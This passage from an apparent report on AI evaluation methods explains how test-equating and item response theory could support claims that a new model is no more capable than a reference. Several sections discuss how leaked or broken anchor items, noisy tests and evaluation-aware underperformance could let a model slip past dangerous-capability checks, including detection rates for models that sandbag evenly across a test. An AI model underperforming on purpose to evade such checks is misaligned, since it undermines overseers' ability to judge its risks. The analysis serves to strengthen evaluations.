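Here F(x) is the share of the group that scored x or less on the revised test, and G⁻¹ finds the score on last year's test with the same share at or below it. If 84% of the group scored 65 or less, the formula finds the score that 84% were at or below last year. With bell-shaped scores on both tests, that is about 72 again. If many models had been bunched near the top of last year's test, the answer would be different, and the equipercentile method would fit the scores better than a straight line could. It also needs more data, and testers usually smooth the results to remove bumps due to chance.

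Prediction uses a formula like the linear one but multiplies the adjustment by ρ, the correlation between the two tests:

y = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

A correlation of 1 means the scores on one test exactly determine the scores on the other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. With a correlation of 0.8, the predicted score is 69.6.

| Method | Candidate's score on last year's scale | Difference from the reference's 71 |
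|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 65 | −6 |
| Mean equating | 75 | +4 |
| Linear equating | 72 | +1 |
| Prediction | 69.6 | −1.4 |

With a margin of 3 points and no allowance for error, the candidate counts as no more capable than the reference under every method except mean equating. Evaluators therefore have to choose the method, as well as the margin, before they see the scores.

Prediction is the most lenient of the three conversions here because it pulls every score towards the group's average. This makes it the most accurate linear guess for members of the group, but it would underestimate a candidate from a much stronger generation. It also works in only one direction, since predicting back from 69.6 to the revised test gives 59.6, not the candidate's actual 65.

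Scale alignment has the opposite weakness, because the formulas give an answer even when the tests have nothing in common. Testers could align two columns of random numbers this way. The correlation shows how much one score can reveal about the other. Knowing the first score reduces the typical error in guessing the second by

1 − √(1 − ρ²)

Moses reports Neil Dorans's argument that testers should publish a concordance only if the correlation between two tests is at least 0.866, and should otherwise use prediction. At 0.866, knowing a score on one test halves the error in predicting the score on the other. The invented tests above have a correlation of 0.8, so they wouldn't qualify for a concordance.

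Links between real tests of the same subject can also be inaccurate. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) describes how Virginia linked its old and new school tests when it changed them in 1997. Among 596 students aged 13 and 14, scores on the old and new mathematics tests had a correlation of 0.81, so knowing a student's score on one would have reduced the error in guessing the other by about 41%. The link predicted the state's overall results well, but the results of individual school districts differed a lot from the predictions.

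### What makes scores interchangeable?

Holland and Dorans list five requirements for calling a link an equating:

- Same construct: both tests measure the same ability.
- Equal reliability: scores on both tests are equally precise.
- Symmetry: converting a score to the other test and back gives the original score.
- Equity: it makes no difference to any test taker which test they take.
- Population invariance: the conversion comes out the same whichever group evaluators use to estimate it.

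Moses adds that testers must give both tests under the same conditions and that reliability should be high as well as equal. Small changes in conditions can matter a lot. In 1984, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what pupils know, changed how it measured reading in several ways. The 1986 results showed large falls in reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds. According to the National Research Council, later studies found several very small effects, none of which could have caused the falls alone. An AI test can change in similar ways when evaluators update the tools, the time limit or the program that grades the answers.

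Equity is the hardest requirement to meet. Frederic Lord, a testing statistician, introduced it in 1980. Brennan (2022) explains that people with the same true score (their average over endless repetitions of a test) should have the same distribution of scores on one form as of converted scores on the other. This means their scores must vary in the same way as well as have the same average. Lord proved that tests with measurement error can't fully meet this condition unless they are so alike that they don't need equating. Testers therefore treat it as an ideal to get close to. Moses describes a case where they can get fairly close. If two tests measure the same thing, are equally reliable, and have true scores with a straight-line relationship, linear equating matches both the average and the spread of scores at every level of ability.

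*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critique from supporters of the Rasch model described below, disputes the list. It calls equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement and points out that Lord didn't list it. But Lord's equity condition rules out unequal reliability, because a less reliable test spreads the scores of equally able people more widely.

Reliability also matters because people can take advantage of a noisy test. The National Research Council repeats the old testing lore that a weak student who can choose between two forms should take the less reliable one, since it offers a better chance of a score that is too high. A developer who wants to skip a dangerous capability evaluation has the same incentive, since a less reliable test also offers a better chance of a score that is too low. Suppose a model's true score is 53 and it must score below 50 to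 pass. If the typical error is 2 points, it has about a 7% chance of passing by luck. With a typical error of 6 points, the chance is 31%. Equating the two tests to put them on one scale can't make the less reliable one more precise.

Population invariance is easier to check, because evaluators can estimate the conversion separately for each subgroup and compare the results. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced a measure of how much the conversions differ. For a score x, it is

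RMSD(x) = √(Σ w_g [e_g(x) − e(x)]²) / σ_Y

Here e(x) is the converted score based on the whole group, e_g(x) is the converted score based on subgroup g alone, and w_g is that subgroup's share of the test takers. Dividing by σ_Y expresses the result in standard deviations of the test that supplies the scale. A related measure averages the squared differences over all scores before taking the square root.

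Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 12, and two equal subgroups have conversions 2 points above and 2 points below the overall one. The RMSD is 2/12, or about 0.17. It is also about 0.17 if the overall conversion is off by two thirds of a point for 90% of test takers and by 6 points for the other 10%. If the candidate belongs to that 10%, the RMSD understates its error because it averages over everyone. Kolen and Brennan, whose textbook Moses draws on, recommend also comparing the subgroups' conversions directly.

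### Putting questions and test takers on one scale

The methods so far convert total scores. Item response theory (IRT) works with individual questions, and estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker on the same scale. In the Rasch model, its simplest version, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

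The two-parameter model adds a number a for each question, called its discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A question's discrimination is how steeply the chance of answering it correctly rises with ability. A question with high discrimination separates test takers whose ability is just below its difficulty from those whose ability is just above it.

The predictions depend only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change them. Testers therefore have to choose a zero, often the average difficulty of the questions they are analysing. *Linking and Equating (2014)*, a guide to the Rasch model, notes that a reading test for pre-school children and a postgraduate test on Middle English literature would then both have an average difficulty of zero. A child and a postgraduate could each have an ability of 1.2 on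 their own test. The same is true of AI tests, so an ability of 1.2 on this year's scale can't be compared directly with 1.5 on last year's.

Anchor items, which appear on both years' tests, make it possible to put the scores on one scale because their real difficulty should be the same in both years. In the Rasch model, evaluators subtract each anchor's difficulty on the new scale from its difficulty on the old one, average the differences, and add that average to every ability on the new scale.

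In the two-parameter model the size of the units can also differ, so the conversion needs a multiplier A as well as a shift B:

θ_old = Aθ_new + B

The mean/sigma method calculates both from the anchors' difficulties:

A = SD(b_old) / SD(b_new)

B = mean(b_old) − A × mean(b_new)

SD is the standard deviation. Evaluators convert difficulties the same way as abilities and divide discriminations by A, which leaves every predicted chance of success unchanged.

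The Stocking-Lord method uses the anchors' discriminations, which the mean/sigma method ignores. For each level of ability, evaluators add up the chances of answering each anchor correctly, which gives an expected score on the anchors. They do this once with the old estimates and once with the converted new ones, then choose the A and B that bring the two curves of expected scores closest together. Evaluators can instead analyse all the answers from both years at once, which puts every question and test taker on one scale from the start.

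*Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using anchor items or shared test takers to put scores from different AI benchmarks on one scale. Some capability indices already use similar ideas.

### A worked example, with and without a leak

Suppose the reference model has an ability of 1.5 on last year's Rasch scale and the candidate has 1.2 on this year's. The two tests share three anchor items.

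| Anchor item | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | Shift | New scale if item 3 leaked | Shift if item 3 leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

Without a leak, all three anchors are 0.4 lower on the new scale. Adding 0.4 to the candidate's ability gives 1.6, which is slightly above the reference, although the candidate was lower before the conversion.

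That lead of 0.1 is uncertain, and the link itself adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the standard errors are 0.2 for the candidate, 0.2 for the reference and 0.1 for the link. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.3

The 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.59. The margin would have to be more than 0.59 for this result to show that the candidate is no more capable than the reference. On a question that the reference gets right half the time, a model 0.59 ahead would succeed 64% of the time.

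More questions would make both ability estimates more precise but wouldn't remove the error in the link, which depends on the number of anchors and how many test takers answered them. By a rule of thumb for the Rasch model, reducing the link's error to 0.1 with only three anchors takes about 400 test takers on each test.

Suppose the third anchor leaked, and this year's models learned the answer in training. The question now looks much easier than it did last year, with a difficulty of −0.4 instead of 1.1. The average shift rises to 0.9, which moves the candidate to 2.1. With the same standard errors, the interval for its lead over the reference runs from about 0.11 to 1.09. The lead is now statistically significant because of one leaked question, whereas before the test couldn't tell the two models apart.

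Here the error makes the candidate look too capable, so a developer who wanted to skip an evaluation would run one unnecessarily. An anchor that has become harder makes the candidate look less capable than it is. Suppose the third item is a hacking task that depends on old software and now often crashes, so its difficulty on the new scale is estimated at 2.6. The average shift becomes −0.1 and the candidate's score drops to 1.1. The upper end of the interval is then only 0.09 above the reference, so a margin of 0.1 would be enough to clear the candidate.

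Evaluators could catch the leak by comparing the individual shifts of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.9, since the third is much larger than the others. Dropping the third item, or using the median shift instead of the average, brings the candidate back to 1.6. But if two of the three anchors had leaked, the one that hadn't would look like the mistake. Anchors are also always old questions, which have had the most time to leak.

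Evaluators could not detect the leak from the standard error of 0.1 because, as Moses explains, standard errors for equating usually treat the questions as fixed and count only the chance variation in who took the test. If evaluators instead estimated the link's error from the disagreement among the three anchors, it would be 0.5. The interval for the candidate's lead would then run from about −0.34 to 1.54, which is wide enough to show that the link is unreliable.

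More flexible methods can be more fragile. With the leaked anchor, the difficulties appear only half as spread out on the new scale as on the old one, so the mean/sigma method sets A to 2 and B to 1.3 and moves the candidate to 3.7.

### Why the United States didn't get a common scale

In 1997, President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Some opponents suggested linking the tests that states and schools already used, which would allow scores to be compared without a new test. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether scores from existing state and commercial tests and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) could be put on a single scale.

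A National Research Council committee concluded that putting scores from many different tests on a single scale was "not feasible", and neither was reporting individual students' results from those tests on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) scale. Linking fewer tests wouldn't help much unless they were very similar. The committee accepted that statisticians could calculate the links, but objected that the linked scores could mislead people about what a student knew.

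The tests differed in too many ways to be put on one scale. Two mathematics tests for the same age could cover different topics, and one might use multiple-choice questions while the other required written solutions. The National Research Council notes that students may leave an unfamiliar type of question blank even if they know the material. Publishers had also defined average performance using different groups of students, so the 85th percentile on one test wasn't the same achievement as the 85th percentile on another.

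Earlier attempts showed how much these differences mattered. In North Carolina, researchers gave 2,824 students questions from both the state mathematics test and NAEP. The link predicted statewide results with only modest error, but the researchers had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. A study of four states found that the 95% confidence interval for one student's linked score spanned almost two standard deviations. For a student with an average linked score, that interval would run from roughly the 16th percentile to the 84th.

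The difference in a link's accuracy for groups and for individuals matters for AI because a claim of equivalence is about one model. In a state average, many errors for individual students cancel out. A candidate model is like a single student, so a link that gets the average right for a hundred models could still be badly wrong about the candidate.

Incentives can also make links between tests less accurate. California considered letting school districts choose from a list of tests and linking the results to rate schools. Many people feared that districts would pick the test closest to what they already taught, because high scores could earn schools money. California dropped the plan and chose one test for everyone. In Kentucky and North Carolina, where results on the state tests had consequences, scores rose somewhat more on those tests than on NAEP. The National Research Council expected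 any initial link to become less accurate as teaching moved closer to the state test. AI developers who train models for the skills in a popular benchmark could weaken its links to other tests in the same way.

The committee's evidence also includes some successes. In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight reading tests that made up almost 90% of those used in the states. It involved about 200,000 students in its first phase and 21 groups of about 5,000 in its second. The tests were similar enough for the links to be reasonably accurate, although the relationships between the tests differed among racial groups. But the results were out of date by the time they came out, mainly because the publishers had changed the tests.

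## Do these methods work when the test takers are AI models?

Evaluators already use methods like these to compare AI models that never took the same test. The best-known result is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI built the index because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning new models get nearly everything right and can no longer be told apart by their scores. Models released a few years apart therefore have few useful scores in common.

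### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter IRT formula with a whole benchmark in place of one question. A benchmark with a steep slope saturates quickly.

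Two models that took different benchmarks can be compared through other models that took both. If every slope is 1, the formula gives scores of 50%, 73% and 88% when capability exceeds difficulty by zero, one and two units. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 73% on a hard one, and neither took the other's benchmark. A third model took both and scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. The third model is therefore one unit ahead of the old model, and the new model is one unit ahead of the third. The new model is then two units ahead of the old one, and its expected score on the easy benchmark is 95%.

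The comparison relies entirely on the third model. If that model saw some of the easy benchmark's answers in training and would otherwise have scored 73%, the new model's real lead over the old one is one unit, half the estimate.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To make sure the data overlapped enough, they dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then computed the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best predicted the scores. Because the formula depends only on differences, they fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index now combines 41 benchmarks and uses different units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium effort setting, at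 150.

The predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Knowing a model's capability therefore reduces the typical error in guessing its score by about 46% in the first group and 56% in the second. Dorans's rule for publishing a concordance requires a reduction of about 50%, so the index is close to that standard.

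But a wide range of models makes any link look strong. The data include models as far apart as Claude 2.0 and GPT-5, which almost any test could distinguish, while claims of equivalence usually concern models much closer in capability. Ho and colleagues found their ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other, which is only about five percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and scores near 50%. Their error bars show how far an estimate can move before the overall fit gets 5% worse. These aren't confidence intervals, so they can't be used for the two one-sided tests, which compare a confidence interval with an equivalence margin.

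### What kind of link is this?

In Holland and Dorans's terms, the index is a scale alignment, like the concordance between the SAT and the ACT. The index clearly meets only one of the five requirements for equating.

| Requirement | Does the index meet it? |
|---|---|
| Same construct | No. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, writing, images and more |
| Equal reliability | No. They differ in length, quality and testing conditions |
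| Symmetry | Yes, except for scores of 0% or 100% |
| Equity | No. A model that is unusually good at coding does better if its tests are mostly coding benchmarks |
| Population invariance | Doubtful. The predictions are wrong in different directions for different developers' models |

The evidence on population invariance comes from the prediction errors. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If Epoch AI estimated a conversion between these two benchmarks from Claude models alone, it would differ from one estimated from Gemini models.

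Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. They also note that because the index uses each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions, splitting a benchmark into two halves doubles its influence. Many of the scores come from outside sources that tested different models in different ways. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet.

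These problems matter a lot for a claim that one candidate is no more capable than one reference, but less for the index's main purpose of tracking progress over several years. Some developers also have their own versions. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic adapted the method for internal use with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect those benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

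### How many models does item response theory need?

Analysing individual questions would solve the problem of splitting benchmarks, but it needs much more data. Human tests usually have many people and few questions. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) analyses 504 sets of human answers, each from at least 500 people. The typical set has about 1,410 people and 19 questions. AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and fewer than 200 models. If the stronger models in a small group happen to all solve a question and the weaker ones all fail it, the best-fitting discrimination for that question is infinite.

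Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much harm this does. They took question characteristics and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and used them to generate artificial results under three common IRT models. Because they had chosen the true values themselves, they could check whether an estimation tool recovered them. They did this under 18,000 different conditions with four tools:

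- marginal maximum likelihood, the usual method for human tests, which averages over an assumed distribution of ability
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long series of random samples of plausible values
- variational inference, a faster approximation to that kind of sampling
- a neural network of the type that *Lost in Benchmarks?* proposes for AI benchmarks

The classical tools could become too slow to use on large benchmarks, and the tools that could handle that size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. An evaluator with a large benchmark and a small, clustered group of models may therefore have no good option.

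Groups of AI test takers are usually small and clustered. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* could draw on hundreds of large human data sets, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter, lists public question-by-question results on Cybench for only eight models. For WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, it lists the questions but no models' answers. Ability estimates in *Messier* (2026), a large collection of results from AI agents, have a longer tail of weak models than of strong ones. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat each model's ability as a separate unknown, so they don't have to assume any distribution of abilities, but their theory requires large numbers of both models and questions.

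A simpler IRT model can need less data. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test takers too few to recover items' characteristics well. Bulut's simulations used as few as 27 agents, and the estimated task difficulties still had an average correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. This is probably because Bulut used a version of the Rasch model, which doesn't estimate discrimination, and drew abilities from bell curves. On real results from 166 agents, a Rasch model and a two-parameter model gave almost the same abilities, with a correlation of 0.995. So estimates of ability can be fairly robust even when estimates of each item's discrimination aren't. This helps with ranking models, but the Stocking-Lord method of linking relies on the discrimination estimates.

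Jiang and colleagues recommend simulating results from one's own fitted model and checking whether the method recovers the values used in the simulation. Bulut followed this advice. Any safety case that uses IRT should include this check as a minimum requirement. It takes little work and would show whether the data could support the claim even if the IRT model were correct.

### Links between versions of a benchmark

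Linking whole scores also takes a surprising number of shared models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa audits the public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026, including the time horizons published by METR, which tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Seven models in Costa's sample have results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's test.

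If version 1.1 were harder or easier than version 1.0 by a constant factor, the ratio between two models' time horizons would be the same on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating the two sets of results would have a slope of 1. Costa estimates a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, an eightfold gap between two models on version 1.0 becomes a twelvefold gap on version 1.1, so it would be wrong to convert between versions by multiplying every result by the same number.

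The interval is wide because seven models are too few. Costa calculates that links like this one can reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 shared models, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores.

Costa also compares MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder test that requires more reasoning and has more answer options. For the six models with scores on both tests, the slope is 0.98 when scores are converted to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), 1.31 when they are left as percentages, and 1.98 when they are converted to the logarithms of the percentages. An analyst who hadn't chosen a scale in advance could therefore report either a simple shift or a large change in spread from the same 12 scores.

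### Short tests and changed models

IRT has been more successful at shortening tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, collected answers from 192 AI models to 5,255 questions in eight safety benchmarks. The researchers used a two-parameter IRT model, which was unstable on its own. When they fitted it to half of the AI models and picked the 25 most discriminating questions from AdvBench, those questions kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

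These benchmarks mostly measure how models behave. Five of them count refusing a harmful request as the correct answer, so high "ability" means that a model refuses a lot, whatever it knows. The study is therefore evidence that the statistics can work on AI data, but not that they can measure dangerous capability.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three main factors behind the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Together these explain 77% of the variation in the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, compared with 47% for a single factor. Models that did well on the refusal tests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, the benchmark that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.

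Three fixed tests of 25 questions each, less than 2% of the suite, estimated the three factors for models that hadn't been used to choose the questions. The refusal test ranked those models almost as the full benchmarks did, with a correlation of 0.94. Adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the model's earlier answers, needed about ten questions to estimate scores on several individual benchmarks, 97% to 99% fewer than the full benchmarks use. But their advantage over randomly chosen questions shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 questions, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

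Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tackled the harder problem of predicting a model's scores on tasks it hadn't taken. Their data set, WILD, contains the answers of 65 models from 26 organisations to the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their method used a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 points. With 128 questions, the error was less than 6 points.

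That is impressive for 16 questions but not precise enough to show equivalence within 5 points. Using eight times as many questions improved the result only a little, so most of the remaining error probably comes from skills specific to each task and from noise in the scores being predicted. The test was also easier than predicting the next generation of models, because Krumdick and colleagues divided the 65 models at random. The models used to fit the method therefore included some released around the same time as each "new" model, and probably some related to it. Their main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are now the most capable models.

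A test can also correlate highly with a full benchmark and still have errors large enough to matter for equivalence. Bulut's adaptive test of 25 programming tasks has a correlation of 0.98 with the full 500-task benchmark. Across agents scoring from 0.4% to 79.2%, that correlation still leaves a typical error of about 0.35 units of ability. On a task that the reference solves half the time, a candidate 0.35 units ahead would succeed 59% of the time.

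Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used IRT to check whether a model had changed, comparing individual answers as well as scores. Tests of 40 questions could separate all but 41 of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. Even within those 41 pairs, the two models' answers were scored differently on a median of 1,052 questions, about a fifth of the total. The researchers then collected new answers from 16 model services and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models by comparing these with stored answers.

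They then told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, to imitate a model that behaves differently during tests. If a model did this only on some questions, its pattern of answers became improbable for its estimated ability, and a statistical check caught at least 80% of cases. If it did so on every question, the same check caught only 35%, at a threshold that also flags 10% of normal models. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84%. A new candidate has no earlier estimate, so an evaluator would have only the weaker check to detect underperformance that is even across a test. The researchers note that these instructed models may be easier to catch than models trained to evade detection.

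### Families, scaffolds and generations

Statistical methods for human tests usually treat test takers as independent. AI models often aren't, because developers build many of them from the same base. Xie and colleagues used results from 4,272 models on a public leaderboard and found that about 98% were community-made variants, mostly of a small set of closely related models.

Related models provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 100 models come in ten families of ten, and results on a question have a correlation of 0.5 within a family. The formula for grouped questions, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, also works for grouped models and gives 5.5. Dividing 100 by 5.5 shows that the models provide about as much information on a question's difficulty as 18 independent ones. With 20 anchor items and such a group taking each test, the Rasch rule of thumb from the last section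 gives a link error of about 0.18, compared with 0.08 for 100 independent models.

It is unclear what counts as one test taker, because an AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries. In Bulut's data from SWE-bench Verified, 93 of 111 models appear with only one scaffold, so a high score could be due to either. Where models and scaffolds overlap, models account for 81% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 14%, and particular combinations for 5%. These combinations can still matter in a single comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored 26% with that scaffold and 38% to 39% with two others. A comparison using only that scaffold would have greatly exaggerated the gap between the two models.

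A question can also be easier for one model family than for another with the same overall ability, which testers call differential item functioning. Suppose two models have equal overall ability, but one developer trained its model heavily on browser security. That model might succeed on a browser question 73% of the time and the other 50%. If five of 20 anchor items were like this and the models did equally well on the rest, the first model would score about 6 percentage points higher on the anchors.

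To find such questions, testers match test takers on ability and compare how often each group succeeds. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains why this is difficult for benchmarks translated into several languages: the language affects how well models do overall, so there is no neutral way to match them. Small samples are another obstacle. Detecting a difference between 50% and 73% on one question, with the usual 5% cut-off and 80% power, takes about 65 independent models from each family. Even Alibaba has only 36 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' sample, and they aren't independent or equally able. Checking groups of related questions is more realistic, and Ho and colleagues' prediction errors revealed differences between Claude and Gemini this way.

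School testers often remove questions with differential item functioning because they are unfair to one group. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities shouldn't do that automatically. If a question tests a realistic attack and the candidate model is unusually good at it, removing the question would hide a dangerous capability that the evaluation is meant to detect.

The population of test takers also changes with every generation of models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that IRT difficulty estimates depend on who took the test, although in theory an item's difficulty doesn't, apart from the choice of scale. It also warns that IRT can't predict results on questions that weren't part of the original analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their short tests may not stay informative for future models. Evaluators who calibrate a test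 on models that mostly fail it have little basis for estimating how difficult its items will be for a model that mostly succeeds.

### Better anchors

The same changes affect anchor items. The last section showed how one leaked anchor could move a candidate's estimated ability. Saturated anchors do less damage but are nearly useless. In the Rasch model, the information from a question is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a right answer. A question that models get right 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information as one they get right half the time, and a question they get right 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth as much.

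Replacing questions regularly avoids both problems but leaves fewer anchors. LiveCodeBench, which takes new problems from programming competitions, had 1,055 problems and 72 models in the version that Stanford AIMS Lab describes. Older models had been tested on only 713 or 880 of those problems.

Evaluators could keep a set of anchors private and reuse it in each version. This lowers the risk of leaks, but an outside evaluator who tests a closed model usually has to send the questions to the model developer's servers. The set also needs some questions that are too hard for today's models, so that it still works for the next generation.

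Adaptive tests would help by giving each model only a few questions, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for it. Their serious disadvantage for a claim of equivalence is that the reference and the candidate would answer different questions. The comparison would then depend on accurate estimates of question difficulty, and evaluators would lose the precision they gain from comparing answers question by question.

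### Testing the reference model again

If the reference model is still available, evaluators can avoid most of these problems by giving it the candidate's test. In the Rasch model, a model's log-odds of answering a question correctly are θ − b, its ability minus the question's difficulty. For a candidate C and a reference R on the same question, the difference is

(θ_C − b) − (θ_R − b) = θ_C − θ_R

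The difficulty cancels out, so it no longer matters whether this year's questions are harder, whether an anchor broke, or whether there were enough earlier models to estimate b. There is also no link error, because the scores don't need to be linked. Evaluators can also use the same scaffold, computing budget and grader for both models. Costa cites an evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that combined IRT with fixed scaffolds, fixed limits on the amount of text a model could process, and unpublished tasks.

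The candidate may still have seen questions in training that didn't exist when the developer trained the reference. Some questions may also still favour one model family, as may the shared scaffold. Running both models in two or three scaffolds and comparing each model's best result would reduce the risk of scaffold bias.

The margin may also need converting. Suppose a regulator and a developer agreed on a margin of 3 points on last year's test because that kept a candidate safely below the danger threshold. Scores on the revised test in the last section's example were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 15 instead of 12, so the same margin is 3.75 points on that test. Mistakes in converting the margin do much less harm than mistakes in converting scores. In that example, choosing mean equating instead of linear equating moved the candidate's score by 3 points, which is the whole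 original margin, but it changes the margin by only 0.75 points.

When the reference model is no longer available, the next best option is to run other models that took last year's test. Costa recommends choosing them deliberately to cover the whole range of scores and several families. He estimates that a reasonably precise link requires 23 to 31 models, so this would cost far more than keeping one old model, and a version of it without safeguards, available for testing.

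## Is one score enough, or must the whole profile match?

When both models take the same tests, the candidate does better on some and the reference does better on others. Evaluators can combine the results into one score, called a capability index, or report a capability profile, which has a separate score for each domain or skill. A candidate can match the reference on average and still be better at something dangerous, as in the example of Heron and Wren.

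### The case for one number

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), analyses how 100 open-weight models did on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. A single estimate of each model's general reasoning correlates with scores on the six reasoning benchmarks at 0.67 to 0.97.

The same estimate also tracks dangerous knowledge. On WMDP, a test of such knowledge, Ai2 gives models higher scores for refusing or answering wrongly. These scores have a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning, so models that reason better tend to reveal more dangerous knowledge. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the overall pattern to human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why an IQ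 score can summarise their results.

If dangerous skills rise with general ability, a general benchmark score gives a first estimate of them with little extra work. Developers already run general benchmarks on every model they release, and these tests don't require biologists or a laboratory.

A single threshold also leaves a developer less room to choose favourable tests. Suppose a candidate is truly better than the reference by one standard error on each of ten independent tests. It has a 16% chance of scoring lower than the reference on any one test. A developer who runs all ten has an 82% chance of getting at least one such result, and could publish only that one.

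### Companies that tried simple triggers

Magic, a company that builds coding models, set a rule based on one benchmark score. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review of 12 companies' policies, quotes the rule. If a model scores above 50% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous capability evaluations to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the evaluations aren't ready by then, Magic must halt development. METR still listed the policy among existing policies in December 2025.

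Magic's threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench was close to the frontier of mid-2024. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies with less advanced models, gives a score of 48.8% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from that spring. But LiveCodeBench's problem set keeps growing, so 50% on one version may take more skill than 50% on another. Magic's policy also covers biological weapons, but a model that was good at biology and mediocre at programming wouldn't reach the threshold. This matters less for a company that only makes coding models than it would for Google.

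xAI, the developer of Grok, has moved away from numbers. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) suggested limits for individual benchmarks, such as 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists average 22.1%. By August, the framework that xAI (2025) adopted had two limits of a different kind. A model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, and answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Both limits were still there in the version that xAI (2025) issued in December. They measure a propensity and a safeguard, so a model could meet both while being far more capable than its predecessor.

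xAI (2026) no longer gives either limit in the part of its June 2026 framework on accepting risks. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins without figures, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

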